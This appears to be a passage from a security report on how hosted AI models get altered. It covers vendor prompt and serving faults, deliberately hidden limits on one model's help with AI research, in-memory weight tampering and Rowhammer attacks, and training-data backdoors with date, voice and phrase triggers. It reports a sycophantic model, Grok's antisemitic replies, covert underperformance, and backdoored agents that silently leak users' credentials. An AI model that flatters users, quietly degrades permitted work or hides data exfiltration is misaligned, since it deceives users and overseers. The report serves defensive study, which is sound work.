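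Some of these changes were unauthorised, some were accidents, and in one case the company limited its model on purpose. Only the unauthorised changes count as vendor-side compromise. But an attacker would alter the same prompts, routing and serving code, so the other cases also help show how fast an alteration spreads and how long it can last.

### Unauthorised edits to Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In February 2025 an employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, gives the account of Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder. Babuschkin said that the employee had thought the change would help and had not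 asked anyone to confirm it. Musk was not involved, according to Babuschkin, and xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out.

The edit would have been hard to spot from Grok's replies alone, because a user who asked who spreads misinformation would have received a fluent answer with no sign that certain sources were missing. Users found the edit because xAI let them read the system prompt. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working, which is fair, but this check works only if outsiders can read the prompt that is actually in use. He did not say when the edit went live, so it may have been in place for minutes or days.

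The second edit was far more obvious. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and received an explanation of the genocide claims and a South African protest song.

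Aric Toler, a *New York Times* journalist, noticed the pattern that same Wednesday, according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025). The replies stopped within a few hours, Platformer reports, and many were deleted. xAI did not explain what had happened until late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day.

The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised to add checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, because whoever made the May edit had bypassed the existing review process. Finally, it said it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

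xAI did not name the person responsible or publish the wording of the May edit, so the description of it as unauthorised rests on the company's word. The promised checks on employees suggest an insider. An outsider with a stolen employee login could presumably have made the same edit. The edit applied to the bot on X, so a business that sent Grok its own system prompt through a separate endpoint was probably unaffected.

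Grok went wrong again in July 2025, this time because of an accident at xAI. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that fed into the bot, which unexpectedly restored old, discarded instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without prompting. xAI's staff saw bad replies the next morning and tested the instructions piece by piece to find the lines at fault. The update had been live for 16 hours when the company disabled the bot.

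The fault this time was in the code that supplied the instructions, and nobody had defied the company. The checks promised in May targeted employees who edit the prompt, so they might not have caught it. xAI had also promised to publish its prompts, but this did not help. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, found that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the entire history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. A published prompt is good evidence of the prompt in use only if something ties the two together, such as attestation that covers system prompts.

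### Three overlapping faults in Claude

The longest-lasting changes were accidents that made Claude's answers worse but not bizarre. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced three separate faults within about three weeks. It offers Claude directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and runs it on three types of chip. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes. The details below come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September.

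| Fault | Cause | Dates | Share of requests | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same user |
| Stray characters | A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips | 25 to 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1; until 2 September for Sonnet 4 | No figure published | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in computer code |
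| Lost tokens | New code exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that prepares code to run on TPUs | From 25 or 26 August; reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | No figure published | Inconsistent: a prompt could work once and fail the next time |

On 29 August a routine change made the misrouting worse. Anthropic adjusted how it spread traffic across its servers and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too. A fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of clients. Even in the worst hour, only 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

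Exposure also depended on where clients bought the model. On Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults did not reach either service. Comparing outputs from two services might have revealed a difference, but clients that bought only from Anthropic could not do this.

The third fault was the hardest to diagnose. Claude writes each token by calculating a probability for every possible token and then picking at random from the most likely ones. The model is too large for one chip, so several chips have to compare results to find the most likely tokens. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the list. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so they could give different answers about which token was most probable. Engineers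 added a workaround.

In late August 2025 they rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

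At least two of these faults did not involve the weights, so if an attacker had caused them on purpose, comparing the stored model file with a clean copy would have shown no difference.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks and spot checks, and releases them to a small group of users first. It gives several reasons why these safeguards failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a reply with one bad token can still end in the right answer and score full marks. The benchmark results were also noisy, and the company did not run its quality tests continuously on the live systems, where the misrouting was happening.

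Even a test on the live systems could easily have missed the first fault, which misrouted 0.8% of traffic. If the fault were severe and made a misrouted request 50 percentage points more likely to fail, the average score would still fall by only 0.4 points. That is well within the chance variation of a test with a few hundred questions.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. Prime Intellect faced a similar difficulty after its swap because it had no stored replies to review.

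By then the faults overlapped. One user might see Thai characters, another might get poor answers all afternoon from the same misconfigured server, and a third might have no trouble at all. The reports seemed to contradict one another and did not point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but the engineers considered that change routine and did not immediately connect the two.

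On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and mitigated each one. Five days later, the routing fix was still being rolled out to Bedrock. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on live systems.

Similar problems recurred in the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time they affected only Claude Code and two related products, not clients who called the models directly. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test, and two unrelated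 internal experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

On 16 April, after weeks of internal testing had found no harm, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. A third change, in March, deliberately lowered the model's default reasoning effort, but Anthropic told users about that one inside the product.

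Outsiders had found some of the symptoms. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed thousands of saved Claude Code sessions and found that the model was doing less research before editing code. Anthropic's account did not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms matched closely. Institutions that save the model's replies could do the same kind of analysis.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

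OpenAI's case was different because its changed model did well in tests with users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please the user. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update changed how OpenAI trained the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

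Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. Users can prefer worse answers, so ratings and complaints may not reveal a change that makes a model tell people what they want to hear.

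The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because a prompt edit takes effect quickly, it can help limit damage, but an attacker could also use one to cause damage quickly.

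OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Users who noticed a change in ChatGPT therefore had little to check their impression against.

### Deliberate limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In one passage of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, Anthropic said the model would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's original wording, that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

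Fable 5 also had restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, but these openly passed requests to a less capable model. With the hidden safeguards, Fable 5 itself still answered. Anthropic said it might limit those answers by modifying the prompt, applying steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction) or using a small amount of extra training of the kind that produces an adapter.

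The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations had sent average amounts of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. The true share was likely lower, because AI developers are probably heavier users than average. Nearly every other client could have tested the model thoroughly and found it normal.

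According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company imposed the restriction because it worried that Claude would speed up the work of other developers who might build similarly dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban would not stop developers who were willing to break the terms.

Anthropic had a separate reason for hiding the limits, which Willison (2026) quotes in full in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with few false positives, and Anthropic could release it sooner.

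Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports their view that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the covert removal of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's.

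Anthropic's point about probing holds for users trying to get around the rules. But a researcher the safeguard flagged by mistake would have had no reason to distrust the answer. The researcher might have abandoned a good idea because the model seemed unable to make it work, and could not have appealed an undisclosed decision.

Anthropic reversed course the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Goldman, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new version. Flagged requests in Anthropic's apps would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Developers calling the model from their own software would by default receive a refusal with a reason.

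Unlike an attacker making a secret change, Anthropic had disclosed the policy. But less than seven weeks before it released Fable 5, it had written in its April account of the Claude Code problems that "We never intentionally degrade our models". Clients who took that as a lasting promise would have had no reason to look for the limits.

### How long each change took to find

The time from change to repair ranged from hours to more than a month.

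| Change | Type | How people noticed | Time until repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok prompt, February 2025 | Unauthorised | Users read the prompt | Unknown; xAI reversed it once users pointed it out |
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | Unauthorised | Off-topic public replies | Hours |
| Grok code, July 2025 | Accidental | Antisemitic public replies | 16 hours, when xAI disabled the bot |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Accidental effect of a planned update | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring | About 5 days |
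| Claude, stray characters, 2025 | Accidental | User reports and an investigation | 8 days |
| Claude, lost tokens, 2025 | Accidental | User reports and an investigation | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model |
| Claude, misrouting, 2025 | Accidental | User reports and an investigation | 30 days to the first fix, longer on Bedrock |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning, 2026 | Accidental | User reports and an investigation | 15 days |
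| Claude Fable 5 limits, 2026 | Deliberate | Readers of the system card | About a day until Anthropic announced visible limits |

Conspicuous changes generally came to light within hours or days, while subtle ones could last for weeks. The stray characters, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer, were a partial exception. They were obviously wrong, but the fault lasted eight days, probably because few users saw it.

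The February edit to Grok and the limits on Fable 5 were subtle too, but people found them quickly once they could read the evidence in documents the vendors had made public. An attacker would not describe the alteration in a system card, and could change the serving code instead of the published prompt.

Grok's reply bot was also unusually easy to watch because its answers were public. One journalist could scroll through replies to hundreds of strangers and see the same topic recur. A bank sees only its own fraud scores, and a hospital only its own summaries. If the same error were spread thinly across a hundred institutions, each might have too few bad answers to suspect anything. Statistical tests for changed behaviour can help a client find shifts that aren't visible in any single answer.

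Anthropic's engineers needed weeks even though they knew what they had changed and could undo suspicious releases to see whether the complaints stopped. An intruder's change would not be on the list of releases. But if the intruder had altered a stored prompt or code, and somebody thought to look, the vendor could find the alteration quickly by comparing it with the approved version.

Frequent legitimate changes also make an attack harder to recognize. A client who notices that a model has become more lenient or forgetful will probably suspect an update before an intruder, and will usually be right. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same model name.

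These cases probably understate how long a subtle alteration can last, because they include only changes that somebody eventually found or that the vendor disclosed. An attacker would also try to hide the change, which nobody responsible for the accidents was doing, and could make it as narrow as the Fable 5 limits.

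## Altering a model in the memory of the machine that runs it

A vendor can find an altered prompt or program by comparing the stored version with the approved one. This comparison won't reveal the change if the attacker alters only the running copy of a model, which sits in the memory of the server's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. After loading the model, the server may not need to read the stored file again for weeks.

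Many safeguards apply only to the model file. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, signs the models it packages so that customers can detect unauthorised changes before deployment. Once the weights are in memory, though, a program or device with enough privileges can change them, and the file will still match its signature. Eclypsium, a hardware security company, calls this an "integrity gap" between the file the operator checked and the model that is running (*AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds*, International Business Times, 2026). The gap also affects adapters and system prompts, which are held in memory too.

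### Eclypsium's demonstration

In one test, described in research published on 29 October 2026, Eclypsium researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised its estimate of how likely China was to invade Taiwan. In another, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the attack took less than a minute and that users had no sign of it.

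Neither answer would look obviously wrong. Nobody can check a forecast about Taiwan on the day it arrives, and a wrong one could still influence a government. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) describes a mistaken AI-assisted intelligence report that could have led the US Navy to stop a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. That was apparently an ordinary error, but a deliberate one could have the same effect.

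The attack depends on privileged access. Kalaycı explains that the attacker must first reach either the data processing unit (DPU), a processor that handles the server's network and storage traffic, or the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff manage the server remotely. Someone who controls the DPU can read and change the code and data in the machine's memory. The attack also works only if certain protections are off. The one-minute figure presumably covers only the alteration, not the earlier break-in.

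Security software usually runs on the server's main processor and watches for suspicious programs and files, so it can easily miss changes made by another component. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes this tampering as invisible to traditional security controls.

Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. Eclypsium also warns that a subtle change could make a model write insecure software, for instance by weakening the checks on digital certificates. The client would still have the faulty code after the vendor had restored the model.

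Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block such attacks. The demonstration assumed that these protections were off, so the reply does not really contradict it. Eclypsium answered that security controls work only as well as operators configure and use them. The risk therefore depends largely on how many operators leave the protections off.

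Eclypsium sells products that check hardware and firmware, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But Nvidia was its partner in the demonstration, and two independent hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. Eclypsium used an Nvidia platform but says the same kind of attack could work on other companies' hardware.

### An edit to one topic

*Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a smaller experiment at Stealthium, which sells GPU monitoring software. The experiment used rank-one model editing (ROME), a technique from 2022. ROME makes a small correction to one of a model's many tables of weights to change the model's answers on a chosen subject.

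A malicious software library on the machine made the edit in GPU memory before the model began answering. Stojaczyk and Tinoco asked the same question with and without the edit, using an identical model file, and got answers with fundamentally different meanings. An investigator would not have found this alteration in any copy of the file, unlike behaviour that an attacker hides in a model during training.

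Ordinary security tools look for opened files, new programs and network traffic, and the edit involved none of these. It looked like the GPU's usual arithmetic. Stealthium says it caught the edit with its own sensor, which traces each job on the GPU back to the code that requested it.

The test model was tiny, with a handful of questions and answers. The experiment shows that the file and the running model can differ, but not that an edit to a large commercial model would affect only one subject.

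### Rowhammer on graphics memory

In both demonstrations, the attacker already had enough access to change the memory directly. Rowhammer is a way to corrupt memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. If a program accesses one row repeatedly, electrical interference can eventually flip a bit in a neighbouring row. The program never accesses that neighbouring row, which may hold another user's data.

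The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number. In one common format, flipping the least significant bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.1%, which would hardly ever matter. Flipping the most significant bit of its exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768, and one weight that large can overwhelm everything else the model calculates.

Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated the first such attack on an Nvidia GPU in July 2025 and called it GPUHammer. By flipping a single bit, they reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models from 80% to 0.1%, The Hacker News reported. The models chose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would also be right 0.1% of the time.

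The GPU was an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with its error correction turned off. Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can repair a flipped bit. Turning it on stopped GPUHammer, and Nvidia advised customers to do so. But on this card, ECC can slow AI models by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory, so operators had some reason to leave it off.

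In April 2026, GPUBreach used flipped bits on a GPU to take control of the host computer. The Toronto team reused GPUBreach's code in a third attack, GPUThor, which they disclosed in August. They tested four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

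The increase matters because an attacker cannot choose which cells are weak. A gigabyte holds about 537 million 16-bit weights. At GPUHammer's rate, at most 16 of them would be vulnerable. On the most vulnerable card in the GPUThor tests, roughly one in 1,400 would be, which gives an attacker a much better chance of finding a useful one.

GPUThor also got past ECC on the A6000. ECC on this card can repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two. If three flip, it may "repair" the wrong bit and report nothing. The researchers hammered one section of the card's memory for a day with ECC on, causing one silent error and 11 that the hardware detected but could not repair. Each detected error stopped everything running on the GPU and left the card unusable until somebody reset it.

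An attacker who tried to rewrite a model this way would therefore crash the card far more often than they silently changed a number, and an operator watching the error counts would probably notice. The route into the host computer is more worrying, because an attacker who controls the host can change any weight without further hammering.

All the cards in the GPUThor tests were workstation models. The largest hosted models generally run on data-centre chips, which use a different kind of memory, so these results provide little evidence about those chips. In 2025 The Hacker News reported that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, was not affected because its memory has error correction built in. That report is somewhat reassuring, but it predates GPUThor, which defeated another form of error correction.

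A smaller inference provider might well use workstation cards such as the A6000, which has 48 gigabytes of memory. A model the size of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would need at least 12 of these cards, while a small model could fit on one.

The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU. A client of a hosted model normally sends only text, so it can't do this. The danger is greater where a cloud company lets several customers run their own programs on one GPU, or where an intruder is already running code on the machine. The Toronto researchers advise against sharing GPUs between customers.

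### Crude damage and targeted changes

GPUHammer did damage that people would notice. If a bank's fraud model suddenly became no better than guesswork, staff would soon see normal payments held and obvious frauds released, and they would stop using it. The bank would in effect have a short period of bad decisions followed by an outage. An attacker who wanted the bank to keep trusting the model would have to change its outputs much less.

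To make a precise edit to a model in memory, the attacker has to know which weights to change. If the weights are public, anyone can study them and prepare an edit before breaking in. If they are private, the attacker would probably have to copy them first or work on them inside the vendor's systems. Hosts of open models are therefore easier targets for a precise edit, even if their security is as good as that of other hosts.

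The evidence that a targeted edit would leave a large model's other abilities intact is weaker than the Taiwan and chest-pain examples might suggest. 何 and Kalaycı do not report how Eclypsium's altered models performed on unrelated questions. The best measurements are still Prime Intellect's tests of its substitute model. That intruder loaded a different set of weights, but the model would have behaved the same way if the intruder had written them directly into memory.

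### One machine or the whole service

Suppose a vendor runs 200 copies of a model and spreads requests evenly among them. Altering one copy in memory would affect 0.5% of requests. If the alteration affected only requests about chest pain, and these made up one request in 1,000, the vendor would send one corrupted answer for every 200,000 requests.

The harm could still be serious. A hospital group that sent 2,000 questions about chest pain a day would receive about ten corrupted answers. A nurse who found one of them odd and asked again would almost certainly reach an unaltered copy, get sensible advice and assume the first answer was a chance error. If the routing was sticky, as Anthropic's was in 2025, a few clients would receive many corrupted answers and most would receive none.

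Reloading clean weights removes the alteration but may leave its cause in place. In Stealthium's experiment, the malicious library edited the model as the model prepared to answer, so it could repeat the edit after every restart until someone removed the library. An intruder in a management controller might also survive a restart, because the controller runs separately from the main computer, and could then alter the model again in under a minute.

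Restarting a machine before saving the contents of its memory can also destroy the evidence. Once clean weights have replaced the altered ones, the vendor may never find out what was wrong or which answers were affected.

To reach every client, an attacker would ordinarily alter the stored file or take over the system that distributes files and software to the vendor's machines. A signature check may expose a change to the file but miss a change to the software. If a vendor installed a poisoned library on all 200 machines, each would load a genuine file, pass the check and then corrupt its own copy of the model in memory. The credential-stealing LiteLLM releases of 2026 reached their victims through this kind of routine installation.

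An attacker could also alter the machines one at a time. If a single stolen login gave access to the management controllers of all 200 servers, and each alteration took under a minute, the whole service could be giving corrupted answers in less than three and a half hours. Memory protections and attestation can make this harder, as can simpler precautions such as ensuring that no single login gives access to every machine.

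## Hidden triggers planted before a model is deployed

An attacker who edits models in memory has to reach each machine and may have to start again after every restart, whereas tampering with training has to succeed only once. The vendor then copies the altered weights to all its machines with a genuine signature, because it signs whatever its own training produced.

If the altered model gave everyone bad answers, people would soon notice. A backdoor avoids this by misbehaving only when a trigger is present. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two sets of behaviour:

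$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_t(y\mid x)&\text{if the trigger }T\text{ is in }x\\ p_b(y\mid x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to request $x$. The model's normal behaviour is $p_b$, and the behaviour the attacker wants is $p_t$. The model usually learns to switch between them from poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen answer. Ordinary examples in the same data teach it to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

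### A credit model with one bad phrase

Suppose a vendor's model scores loan applications for 100 banks, and an attacker has poisoned its training data so that any application mentioning "antique barometers" gets the best possible score. If one honest applicant in 500,000 mentions them, a bank that tests the model on 10,000 old applications has about a 2% chance of including one that triggers the backdoor. Even then, one wrong score in 10,000 would not noticeably change the model's measured accuracy.

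If each bank receives 50,000 applications a year, about ten honest applicants across all 100 banks will set off the backdoor by accident, and it will rarely happen twice at the same bank. The attacker can set it off deliberately at any of the banks by mentioning the barometers in an application.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. A dishonest company trains a loan model for a bank, then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which small details to change to guarantee approval.

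The trigger works only if it reaches the model. If a bank's software passes on only the applicant's age, income and requested amount, a trigger such as a mention of barometers never reaches it. The attacker also faces a tradeoff, because a more common trigger does harm more often but is easier to discover.

### Dates and voices as triggers

Some triggers occur without any action by the attacker. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used the date as the trigger. They fine-tuned two small open models, which means they trained the existing models further on a narrower set of examples. The resulting agents behaved normally until the year in the system prompt reached 2026. After that, they still did what the user asked but also sent the user's credentials to an outside address.

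The backdoor activated on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it. When the models always chose the most likely next word, their replies never mentioned the extra action. The original model, shown the same action, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger poisoned models averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. The smaller ones scored about six points below their original. A careful buyer might have noticed that drop but would not necessarily have blamed it on a backdoor.

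A date is an especially dangerous trigger for a shared model because many system prompts include the current date. Every client could test the model thoroughly in December and start receiving corrupted outputs on 1 January. However, a sudden change at so many institutions would be easier to notice than a few odd loan decisions.

A trigger can also be one person's voice. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, altered speech-recognition models so that the actor Judi Dench's ordinary voice set off the backdoor. They needed only two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with synthetic speech. New recordings of Dench set off the backdoor 90% of the time in one model and 97% in another, while other speakers rarely or never did.

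In a further test, the altered model added a request for a bank transfer to the target's transcript. AI agents that read the transcript carried out the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. But the tampering also raised the share of words that the first model got wrong on one unrelated speech test from 6.7% to 13.2%, so a buyer who compared that model with the original could have noticed the change.

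In principle, an attacker could target a single institution in the same way. A bank's system prompt often contains the bank's name, so a backdoor triggered by that name would affect only that bank's requests.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier assumption among researchers that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

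Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger models more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. At every model size, 100 documents were too few to plant a working trigger, but 250 were enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

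A large training set therefore gives a vendor little protection by itself. An attacker could easily write 250 web pages, but would have more trouble ensuring that the vendor collected them and that its filters did not remove them.

The poisoned models produced gibberish when their input contained the trigger. That is about the simplest thing a backdoor could do, and, like the crude damage from GPUHammer, it would soon lead a client to stop using the model. The result does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to misjudge one kind of borrower while still sounding sensible.

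Souly and colleagues also tested backdoors that made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. They left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned examples. Their largest model was small by current standards, with about one-fortieth as many weights as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

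The date-triggered agents suggest that complicated behaviour may take more poisoned examples to install. In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never installed the backdoor with fewer than 750. They also found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor tended to go off without the trigger, which makes it easier to discover.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to leak users' data when a trigger appeared. They used the benchmarks τ-bench, the customer-service test that Prime Intellect also used, and WebArena, in which agents carry out tasks on websites. They attacked at three points in the supply chain.

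| Point of attack | What the attacker controls | Leaks on τ-bench | Leaks on WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Some of the recorded tasks from which the agent learns | 97% of tasks, with 100 poisoned examples | 99%, with 454 poisoned examples |
| Base model | The model that a developer downloads and then trains on clean data | Over 90% | 100% |
| Environment | A tool or web page that another agent uses while producing training examples | 100% | 92% |

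On τ-bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 caused leaks in 1% of tasks, and 100 caused leaks in 97%.

The third attack is the most unusual because the attacker never touches the training data. A capable "teacher" agent reads malicious instructions on a web page and follows them, and the developer then trains a smaller agent on recordings of what the teacher did. The trigger in this test was the same malicious text, which fooled the smaller agents 17% of the time on τ-bench and 41% on WebArena even without poisoning. The poisoning therefore made an existing weakness much worse.

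The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who checked only task performance would have found nothing wrong. But the test could have missed a small loss of ability, because the τ-bench agents typically completed only 35% to 45% of their tasks and the margin of error was nearly three percentage points either way.

The attack was also easy to hide because leaking data did not stop the agent from finishing its work. An agent trained instead to leave for the attacker's website completed only 5% of its tasks. A wrong credit score would be more like the data leak, since the bank would still get a score in the usual format.

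### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Vendors train a model in several stages, and clients may then adapt it to their own data. A backdoor planted in an early stage has to survive the later stages and any adaptation by the client, and experiments have given conflicting results on how likely that is.

Souly and colleagues found that the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened as they continued to train the model on clean data. They did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Krčo and colleagues removed their voice backdoor entirely by fine-tuning the model on clean data.

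The backdoor in the leaking agents from *Malice in Agentland* was more persistent, surviving training on thousands of clean examples. However, Boisvert and colleagues started this test with models they had poisoned far more heavily than necessary, corrupting half of the training examples for τ-bench and a quarter for WebArena. A backdoor planted with fewer poisoned examples might not have lasted as well.

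In another test, an agent whose training data was only 5% poisoned received further training that rewarded it for completing clean tasks. Its success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent was never penalised for leaking data.

A vendor therefore can't count on ordinary training to remove a backdoor it doesn't know about. An intruder could also poison the last stage of training, or replace the weights just before release, so that little or no later training could weaken the backdoor. Either would take access inside the vendor, similar to that of the intruder who reached customers' datasets and unfinished models at Fireworks AI.

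### How well scanners find backdoors

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, funded work on this problem for several years through a programme called TrojAI. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison. The other works backwards from the model to find its trigger. This second approach was arguably more successful but takes far more computing power.

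The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. The researchers also could not reliably remove a backdoor once they had found it. They found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass, so a scanner's finding a trigger does not prove that anybody attacked the model.

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Microsoft published a scanner that made some progress. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue from there. It repeats this with 510 settings, collects phrases that keep recurring and tries each one as a possible trigger.

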